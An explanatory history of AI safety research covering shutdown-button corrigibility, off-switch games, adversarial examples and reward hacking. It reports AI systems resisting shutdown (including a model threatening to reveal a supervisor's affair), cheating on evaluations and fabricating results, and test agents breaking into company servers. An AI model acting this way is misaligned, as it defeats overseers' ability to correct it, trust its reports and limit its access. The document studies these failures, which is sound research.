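They studied a small case, a machine with a shutdown button. The machine maximizes a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The programmers want to combine two such rules, one for its normal work (U_N) and one that rewards shutting down (U_S), so that the machine

- shuts down when somebody presses the button,
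- does not try to prevent the press,
- does not try to bring it about,
- builds other machines only if they obey the button too, and
- otherwise does its normal work well.

Whether a machine has a reason to resist being switched off depends on how much reward it gets for shutting down. Suppose it expects 10 points from normal work. If shutting down when its off button is pressed earns only 3, the machine has a reason to keep people away from the button, by force or deception. If shutting down earns 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, for example by behaving so alarmingly that somebody presses it. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but its expectations change as it works, and a stroke of luck would make continuing worth more than shutting down.

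Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had proposed a technique called utility indifference that keeps the balance automatically. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the machine first takes an action a, and then the programmers either press the button or don't. If they do, the machine receives U_S plus a correction:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E is the expected value. The correction adds the expected value without the press and subtracts the expected value of shutting down. A machine with this correction shuts down when somebody presses the button, and it will not sacrifice any of its normal work just to make a press more or less likely.

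If a correction fully compensates a machine for failing to shut down properly, the machine won't sacrifice anything to keep its off button working. For example, if it writes software to run the heavy machinery on a building site, it won't spend any time making the machinery obey the button.

The formula also rewards a kind of self-deception. Suppose the machine gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. Now suppose the machine builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The formula values each action by what happens when the button isn't pressed. With the arm in place, that means only the cases where the coin lands heads, so building the arm counts as 10 points. By the same logic, a more powerful machine could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever it lost.

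It is unclear what "shut down" should mean for a machine that is halfway through constructing a building. Stopping at once may endanger people nearby, and dismantling the site safely could take days. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had solved the problem. They did not expect engineers to attach literal shutdown buttons, but studied the button because it was the simplest example of correction they could find.

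### Interrupting a system while it learns

In 2016, Laurent Orseau, who worked at Google DeepMind, and Armstrong took up a more practical version of the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked whether an ordinary reinforcement learning system would learn to avoid interruptions simply because interruptions reduced its reward.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, the more important job. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing for those trips, so outdoor work brings in an average of about 0.5 per attempt. It learns to stay indoors, even though its designers wanted it to go out and the person was only protecting it from the rain.

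Whether a system learns to resist interruption depends on its learning rule. The Atari program used Q-learning, which adjusts Q(s, a) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). A closely related method called Sarsa drops the maximum and uses r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the system actually takes next. If an operator seizes control in situation s′, then a′ is the operator's choice and probably earns little. Sarsa then lowers its value estimates for s′ and the actions that lead there, so it can learn to avoid places where people interrupt it. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, regardless of which action was taken, so the interruption does not affect the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong fixed Sarsa by computing the update with an action drawn from the system's own policy instead of the one the operator imposed.

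They illustrate the difference with a system that discounts the future at γ = 0.5 and chooses between two routes. The first gives a reward of 1 at every step but passes through a spot where an operator may interrupt. The second gives 0.9 at every step, with no interruptions. If the operator never interrupts, the routes are worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, a system that counts the interruptions in its estimates values the first route at no more than 1.75 and switches to the second.

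The guarantee holds only in the limit of endless learning, and it assumes that the designers chose the right reward function. The system must also keep exploring, so during learning a press of the button can take effect only with some probability below 1, which rises towards 1 over time. Orseau and Armstrong didn't know whether every learning method could be made safe in this way. The system also behaves as if it will never be interrupted again, so it doesn't prepare for interruptions it could foresee, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day.

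"Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016) proved that even an idealised agent, able to learn any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, can be designed so that it does not learn to prevent human interruption. The paper offered this as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligence would resist shutdown. The result does show that not every such machine must resist, but designers have to build the property in, and Omohundro had always made an exception for tendencies that somebody explicitly counteracts.

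### Learning what people want

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, which included Stuart Russell, tried to remove the machine's reason to resist by leaving it unsure of its own goal. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) built on inverse reinforcement learning, an existing technique in which a program watches somebody act and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. If the technique is used naively, a robot that watches people in the morning learns to want coffee for itself, which is not what people need from it.

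In the cooperative version, a human and a robot play a game and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. The human knows these preferences, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible set of them. Both therefore do better when the robot learns what the human wants and the human helps by teaching it.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items as a demonstration, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.52 and she ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that initially considers every θ equally likely will conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90 of them, for a total of about 47.8. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth slightly less, but a robot that interprets her choice correctly makes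 50 of each, and the total is 51. A robot that merely watches people can misjudge what they want, partly because acting efficiently is a poor way to teach it their preferences.

### The off-switch game

The same four researchers then applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper cited Alan Turing, who had spoken in 1951 of keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", and contrasted this with Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

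In their game, the robot has a plan but does not know the plan's value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to the human overseeing it with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is real and never makes a mistake, she allows the good plan and stops the bad one, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. The robot therefore serves her best by letting her decide whether to switch it off.

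Now let the human make the wrong choice with probability e. She then blocks some good plans and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This is better than switching off only while e is below 3/7, or about 43 percent. The more confident the robot is that its plan is good, the fewer mistakes it can accept.

| Probability that the plan is good | Acting at once | Waiting for the human | Waiting is best while e is below |
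|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43 percent |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5 percent |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2 percent |
| 1.00 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0 |

A robot that is certain its plan is good expects a worse result if it waits for approval from a person who sometimes makes mistakes. If acting is worth 10 and the person errs 1 percent of the time, waiting is worth 9.9, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. In the first row of the table, when waiting isn't the robot's best option, it turns itself off, which is harmless. In the other rows, it goes ahead without permission.

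Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a more general result. If the robot's estimate of the plan's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · k − |μ| · c

where k measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow a plan rises with its true value, and c is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain and the human is discerning. If she pressed the switch at random, k would be zero and she would be no more informative than a bolt of lightning. This was their main departure from the MIRI work, where the best result was a machine with no stake in the button. In the Berkeley game the robot can gain from leaving the switch alone, because the human's decision tells it something about its own goal.

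### Objections and replies

Soares and colleagues had already objected to relying on uncertainty before the Berkeley researchers published the game. They imagined a machine that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what provides it. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The programmers' mistake was in how they defined the goal, and the machine was uncertain only about the details. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a later version of this objection, from MIRI, in which a machine plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour.

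Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley had a partial reply. A robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, however confident the robot is, and they advised designers to represent a machine's uncertainty accurately. But if the designers have left the truth out of the possibilities the machine considers, it is certain and wrong, as in the table's last row. The researchers left the effects of such modeling errors to future work.

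The dependence on human reliability is harder to judge because it is sometimes desirable. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool certainly should not give the child an off switch. But a very capable machine might come to regard its adult operators in much the same way, and they are the people who would most need the switch to work.

"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges other limits. In the game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is also less useful, and the loss grows as it has more options.

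In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six conditions, an agent will reliably try to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed whenever it prefers what would happen if the button were left unpressed. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to stop. His dog wants to eat disgusting things but drops them when told to. He argues that a sensible machine would likewise treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would end badly, as the robot does in the off-switch game. He thinks anyone who still expects catastrophic resistance has to argue that the machine would be badly confused about people's wishes or indifferent to them. MIRI's drug example describes that sort of confusion but does not show how likely it is.

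Carissa Cullen and colleagues have since built on Thornley's work by training small agents to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. In simple grid worlds, the agents collected nearly as many coins as they could in the time they had and did not favour longer runs. Thorstad objects that when pressing a button would extend a run from two steps to five, the agents choose between the two lengths at random, however many coins they could collect in the extra time.

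### Tests on language models

For a decade these arguments were about hypothetical machines. By 2025 researchers could test them on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can carry out tasks on a computer. That year Anthropic reported a test in which it gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails implying that a supervisor was about to shut it down. The model threatened to reveal the supervisor's affair.

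The most comprehensive study so far, according to Thorstad, is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that continuing would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of trials.

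However, the researchers had told the models to finish the problems and at first had not told them to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added that instruction, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the instructions made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the current task, and to 2 percent only when they gave shutdown priority over everything else.

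Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in 2025 that unclear instructions explained much of the resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that when Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of that team told three leading models exactly what complying with the shutdown would involve, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is hard to reconcile with a settled preference for staying on, since a model with that preference should have had more reason to resist once it was told it would be permanently replaced.

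The Palisade results fit a simpler explanation, that the models gave more weight to the task than to an announcement about shutdown, much as the coffee robot does. The tests therefore support the modest claim that a system may obstruct a shutdown merely because it has a job to finish, but they provide little support for the claim about catastrophe. As Thorstad notes, the study covered a single task in which no serious harm was possible, and most of the persistent resistance came from one model. DeepMind's reply is also narrow, covering three models in the same setting. A system that stops only when people phrase the order carefully is still not corrigible by the standard that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, because an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right words.

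## How did accidents in learning systems become a research agenda?

The work on off switches was about machines that nobody had built, but in the same years existing learning systems failed in ways researchers could examine. In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a list of safety problems that engineers could start working on immediately.

### A panda, a chatbot and a car

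The first of these failures was found in the laboratory. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. They always found one that was hard to see, and could make AlexNet label very different pictures as an ostrich. The altered pictures, which they named "adversarial examples", often fooled other networks as well. In a test on handwritten digits, a smaller network misread 20.3 percent of the digits altered to fool a larger one, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise.

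*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the best-known case. A network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence, then as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence after the researchers added a faint pattern. The pattern changed no pixel value by more than 0.007 on the network's scale, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

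Their explanation starts from the sums inside a network. If every input moves by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by

ε · m · n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. With ε at 0.007 and an average weight of 0.01, the sum shifts by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.03. To find the harmful direction in a deep network, an attacker uses the same calculation that adjusts the weights during training, but applies it to the pixels and increases the error instead of reducing it.

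Adversarial examples showed that a network can score well on ordinary test pictures without having learned what the objects in them are. The weakness is not peculiar to deep learning, since a simple linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6 percent error got 99 percent of adversarial examples wrong. The patterns that cause these errors are very unlikely to arise by chance, so someone has to construct them. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples, its error rate on them fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, but it was still highly confident in its remaining mistakes. The problem persists despite many proposed defences, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists a decade of attacks, defences and attempted explanations.

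The second failure happened in public on Twitter, where Microsoft released Tay on 23 March 2016. Tay was an experimental chatbot that imitated a young American woman. Two days later the company's head of research apologised for its offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). According to eWEEK's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and went on to produce offensive remarks of its own. Microsoft had tested filters on a small group of people. It blamed the tweets on a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability, but The Next Web (2016) noted that the company did not explain what the vulnerability was.

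Without that explanation, Tay provides little evidence about deep learning, because a program can repeat what people type without a neural network. The episode does show that testing a system with cooperative users is a poor way to predict how it will behave with hostile ones.

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode drove under a trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the driver died. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), a report by the US road-safety regulator, explains that the emergency brakes did not engage because they worked only if the radar and the camera agreed that there was a threat. The camera's software relied on a large set of images of vehicles seen from behind, so the side of a trailer was not a valid target. The truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, but he did not brake either.

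Engineers already knew about the limitation involved in the crash, although it looks like a case of a learned classifier meeting something outside its data. NHTSA, the regulator, asked a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed its brakes for crossing traffic. It found no defect. *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, a report by the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on the automation. It added that Tesla's design had allowed the driver of the car to stop paying attention for long periods. The NTSB later gave almost the same explanation for a similar fatal crash at Delray Beach, Florida.

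In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) included Tay, the Tesla crash and biased software for predicting reoffending in a timeline of AI failures, and claimed that such failures were increasing exponentially. The timeline is weak evidence of a trend because it draws largely on news reports from years when both the use of AI and press interest in it were growing. They also said they had left out failures due to deliberate interference, yet they included Tay. Their general rule, "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", gives engineers little guidance.

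### The cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a real AI system. They thought researchers could study accidents without arguments about superintelligence, which tended to become speculative and imprecise. They grouped five problems by how a design can go wrong. Designers may choose the wrong objective, or choose the right one but be unable to evaluate it often enough. Even with the right objective, a system may do damage while it learns, or learn from data that do not prepare it for the conditions it will face. They illustrated each problem with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

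Side effects arise when the objective covers one task and ignores everything else. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses 1 point per step. The direct route takes three steps and knocks over a vase, while a route around the vase takes five. The robot earns 7 points on the direct route and 5 on the longer one, so it breaks the vase. A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the vase would solve this case, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot should leave alone.

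Amodei and colleagues therefore suggested a general penalty for changing the environment. The robot would maximize

R − λ · d(s, s′)

where R is the ordinary reward, s is the present state of the room, s′ is a state to compare it with, d measures the difference and λ sets the size of the penalty. If s′ is the room as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. A better comparison is the room as it would have been if the robot had stood still. Even that is hard to define for a robot carrying a heavy box, since stopping suddenly may be dangerous. The designers also have to decide whether a spinning fan counts as constant change or no change.

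"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considered learning a penalty for side effects from many tasks, because a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. It also considered penalising a robot for acquiring influence, for instance by carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. But the available measure of influence counts how many different outcomes an agent can bring about, not how much they matter, so a button that cuts off power to a million homes scores only one bit. Such a penalty could also give the robot a reason to smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

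### Gaming the reward

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward function in a way that defeats its purpose. The vacuum cleaner in the 2015 research agenda did this when it dumped its dirt to collect it again. If the office robot earns reward for seeing no mess, it can switch off its camera. If its designers notice that good cleaning uses a lot of bleach and reward it for using bleach, it can pour bleach down the drain. The bleach case is an example of Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

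Accidents of this kind had already happened. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would keep time, but the program produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention a program that paused a game to avoid losing and a simulated footballer that kept touching the ball to get credit for possession.

Amodei and colleagues also described tampering with the reward. A sensor or chip has to compute the reward, and a system with a broad enough range of actions could alter the result. If a person gives the reward, the system could earn more of it by deceiving or coercing that person. They called tampering especially hard to prevent.

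Their main suggestion was to make the reward function an active opponent, with a second system looking for situations that the first rated highly and people rated badly. Designers could also combine several reward functions, cap the reward, keep the system from learning how its reward is calculated, or set "trip wires", deliberate weaknesses that raise an alarm when a system exploits them. Each of these measures has gaps. For example, a cap does not stop the robot from switching off its camera, and a sufficiently capable system might recognise a trip wire and avoid it.

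### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar places

"Scalable oversight" is the problem of supervising a system when a proper check takes too much time or effort to repeat often. For an office-cleaning robot, the best test might be how satisfied the owner would be after inspecting the office for hours, but no owner will do that thousands of times during training. A quick look for visible dirt is easier, but it would miss a phone that the robot had thrown away with the sweet wrappers. Amodei and colleagues proposed showing the system its true reward on only a small share of its attempts. It would have to learn which easily checked signals predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so. As a first experiment, they suggested giving the reward on a random 10 percent of attempts at a simple balancing task, to see whether the system would still learn nearly as fast.

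Safe exploration concerns the damage a system can do while it tries things out. The Atari program could press buttons at random because the worst result was a lost game, but a robot testing ways to mop should not try putting the wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can write an override for each known danger, such as making a robot helicopter climb when it gets too close to the ground. This becomes impractical for a system like a power grid, which can fail in too many ways to list. The alternatives include practising in simulation, learning from human demonstrations, and exploring freely only where the system can recover from any mistake. This was probably the most studied of the five problems, but researchers had hardly tested the methods with deep networks.

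Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in situations that differ from its training data. A robot trained in offices without animals, for example, might try to wash a pet with soap. The greater worry is that the system will not detect that a situation is unfamiliar. Some of the researchers had seen this in their own work on speech recognition, where a program trained on clear recordings performed badly on noisy ones and often assigned high confidence to its errors.

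If engineers know how the new situations differ, they can give each training example x the weight

p*(x) / p₀(x)

where p₀ is how common such examples are in training and p* is how common they will be in use. If 10 percent of the training recordings are noisy but half of the real ones will be, each noisy recording counts five times and each clear one about 0.56 times. The method cannot help if the training data contain no noisy recordings at all. It also assumes that the right answer for a given input stays the same, which engineers cannot check without labelled examples from the new setting. Amodei and colleagues therefore also wanted systems that estimate their own error rate in new conditions and ask a person, or act cautiously, when it is high.

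### Why the restatement worked

A week after releasing the paper, Amodei presented it at a conference on AI safety that the White House held with Carnegie Mellon University. *Notes on the Safety in Artificial Intelligence conference*, by an attendee who took the long-term risks seriously, reports that Amodei described worries about general AI and superintelligence as "extreme versions of accident risk". He thought it was too early to work on them directly, and that safety in current systems was the best place to start.

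The audience was receptive to that. According to the same notes, almost nobody there took loss of control seriously, and a mention of superintelligence amused people, but many worried that one bad accident would frighten the public and end research funding. The attendee thought the paper covered much the same ground as MIRI's work in different language and that mainstream researchers received it better. This is one person's impression, and it understates how the paper differed from MIRI's work. Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments on the problems they described, and a student with no opinion about superintelligence could run them.

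### The boat race

Six months later, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI published an example of reward hacking that they had not planned. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

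In a boat-racing game, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, its average score was 20 percent higher than human players'. Google DeepMind (2020) later used the case to explain "reward shaping", which means giving intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which strategy is best, and here they made circling better than racing.

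The boat race involved no danger, and the researchers could see the fault by watching, but it is good evidence that knowing about badly chosen objectives doesn't always prevent them. Amodei had co-written the standard warning about such objectives that same year, and he and his colleagues still included a game with this fault in their own set of tests. OpenAI suggested that a small amount of human feedback might have prevented the behaviour.

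### Learning from human preferences

OpenAI and DeepMind tested that idea together in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which trained agents on people's judgements instead of a score. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward, while people continue to compare new clips.

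The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the reward model gives two clips equal totals, it predicts a 50 percent chance that a person will choose either one. A lead of one point raises the chance for the higher-scoring clip to 73 percent, and a lead of two raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as likely as possible. To save effort, the researchers trained several reward models and mostly asked people about pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differed.

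The method needed little human work. With 700 comparisons, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks. For Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 comparisons. Each comparison typically took a person three to five seconds, so the experiments needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They thought it was unclear how to design a reward function by hand for this kind of behaviour.

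The Atari results were mixed. Agents trained on human judgements never got past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, they did better than agents trained on the real score, because people gave credit for any progress towards passing a car. Each result with real people came from a single run, so luck may have affected it.

A learned reward can be hacked as well. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. Continuing the feedback throughout training corrected this. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added human demonstrations in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their method beat plain imitation in seven of nine games, but they still found cases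 where agents exploited the reward model.

OpenAI later used the method to train the language models InstructGPT and ChatGPT, both released in 2022, with people comparing written answers instead of video clips. Other companies adopted it too. It made chatbots much better at following instructions, but it rewards the answers people approve of, which are not always correct. Anthropic treats sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the same type of failure as the boat race. Oversight has also become harder, because a person can judge a two-second clip at a glance but not a long computer program.

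### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking now interferes with measuring what AI systems can do. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR reported detecting more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* defines cheating as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes in a task.

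METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raises the figure to over 270 hours, eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reported. That is far outside the range the test can measure, since only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model*. METR did not think the model was far ahead of its competitors.

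A high rate of detected cheating may partly reflect good detection. But OpenAI staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so it probably doesn't exaggerate the problem, and in documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The forum post *Your AIs don't do what you want* calls this an egregious case of reward hacking, while METR's August investigation found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked.

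### Social questions in technical form

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" has been criticized for turning social questions into technical ones. Its definition of an accident partly supports this criticism, because it depends on what the designer intended. Under that definition, a system that harms other people while doing exactly what its owner wants has not had an accident. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, fairness, misuse and economic policy separately, as related problems. They called research on these problems urgent and expected it to overlap with their own, but the boundary they drew resembles the later division between AI safety and AI ethics.

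The failures of 2016 also fit the definition of an accident badly. Tay's users set out to corrupt it. In the Tesla crash, the braking system worked as designed, and the NTSB criticized the company for letting drivers rely on Autopilot where they should not have. Better training data might have helped the camera, but someone still had to decide how much driver inattention to allow.

Technical and ethical questions are hard to separate even within "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". One proposed experiment on distributional shift would train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test whether it can detect its own failures on accented speech. This is a technical problem, but for speakers with the accent it is also a question of fair treatment. Side effects raise a similar difficulty. Amodei and colleagues wrote that what really matters is harm to other people's interests, and that nobody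 needs to prevent a side effect everyone likes. They did not discuss what a robot should do when people disagree about whether a side effect is harmful.

One reply to this criticism is that the technical version gave researchers something they could test, and the record mostly supports it. Within a year, preference learning offered a working solution to part of the oversight problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned side effects into a small puzzle in which an agent has to push a box aside to reach its goal. The agent's reward counts only the goal, but a separate performance score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where the agent cannot get it out. Researchers could now measure the difference between doing well on the reward and behaving well. The vocabulary also spread beyond engineering, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*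 (2024) uses both the five problems and the cleaning robot.

Progress on the problems themselves was slower. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) called the 2016 paper a landmark but reported that the best method it described avoided side effects only "to some degree". The Gridworlds test works because its designers had already decided that a box in a corner is worth minus 10. In a real office, the staff would have to agree on what the robot may move.

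## Why did many leading researchers think the alarm was misplaced?

Many senior researchers accepted that learning systems could fail in the ways "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described, but still rejected the warnings about superintelligence. They had several reasons, and a reply to one often did not address the others. The dispute was partly about facts concerning the technology and partly about priorities or newspaper coverage of it.

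### Too early to work on

In 2015 Andrew Ng, who led research at Baidu, compared worrying about evil superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become overcrowded one day, but nobody has landed there yet, so it is hard to know how to prepare. On this view, the danger may be real, but it is doubtful that anyone can usefully work on it now. At the NIPS symposium that December, however, Ng agreed that somebody should work on it.

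The usual reply was that preparing for human-level machines might take longer than building them. *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum in 2014, predicted that such machines would arrive later than most AI scientists expected. It still argued that research should start, because a good outcome would take "several decades of research and coordination effort".

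Most of the profession agreed with Ng on timing. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey in which machine learning researchers read part of an argument by Stuart Russell about the risk from highly advanced AI. Seventy percent said that it pointed to at least a moderately important problem. But 63 percent thought work on that problem was less valuable at present than work on other problems in the field, and only 8 percent thought it more valuable. Nobody could settle in 2016 whether early work would help, because the answer depended on how the eventual machines would work.

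### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun argued that people seek power because evolution gave them the desire for it, and that a machine would not want to dominate anyone unless somebody built in that desire. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) included Oren Etzioni's view that the popular dystopia confused intelligence with autonomy, since a program can play brilliant chess without being able to decide to do anything else.

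This is a good answer to killer-robot films, but the argument about off switches never relied on machines wanting to dominate. In November 2016, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell likewise wrote in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger did not depend on malice.

Much of this exchange was about words, since the skeptics were denying that machines would have human urges, which those raising the alarm had never claimed. The two sides did disagree about a factual question, which was how much autonomy developers would give to capable systems. Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and autonomy is reassuring only if developers keep the two separate.

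### From faster chips to superintelligence

The computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin disputed the forecasts in early 2017. Futurists such as Ray Kurzweil had inferred from Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in the power of computer chips, that machine intelligence would grow in the same way. Dubhashi and Lappin answered that faster hardware does not automatically bring better methods, and that AI had advanced in irregular spurts. Deep learning had succeeded at narrow tasks with large labelled datasets, while most of the world's data has no labels. They also doubted that copying the brain would be a shortcut, because biologists had mapped the nervous system of a tiny worm by 2006 and still understood little about how it worked.

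These are strong points against Kurzweil. But Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close. Dubhashi and Lappin recognised that Bostrom's case was subtler, but thought it showed only that a catastrophe was logically possible. They argued that people can assess the threat of climate change because they understand the science, whereas AI was too immature for anyone to estimate the danger or plan a response.

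Dafoe and Russell also used climate change as a comparison but drew the opposite lesson, that a catastrophe more than 25 years away can still deserve attention. Neither pair claimed to have a reliable probability for the danger. They disagreed about how cautious people should be when nobody can estimate the danger, which is largely a question of values.

The researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey doubted the argument for an intelligence explosion in particular. Half of them gave it a 40 percent chance or less of being broadly correct, and 29 percent gave it more than 60 percent.

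Other sceptics argued that "smarter than human" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell later replied to the writer Kevin Kelly, who had made this argument, in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He said that by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees do well at short-term memory, which is one dimension of intelligence. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them.

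### Nearer dangers

Dietterich and Horvitz did not want to ignore loss of control, but they urged colleagues to concentrate on five nearer dangers: programming errors, cyberattacks, machines that take commands too literally, confused handovers between people and machines, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. As an example of a bad handover, they cited aviation accidents that followed when pilots took over from an autopilot without fully understanding the situation.

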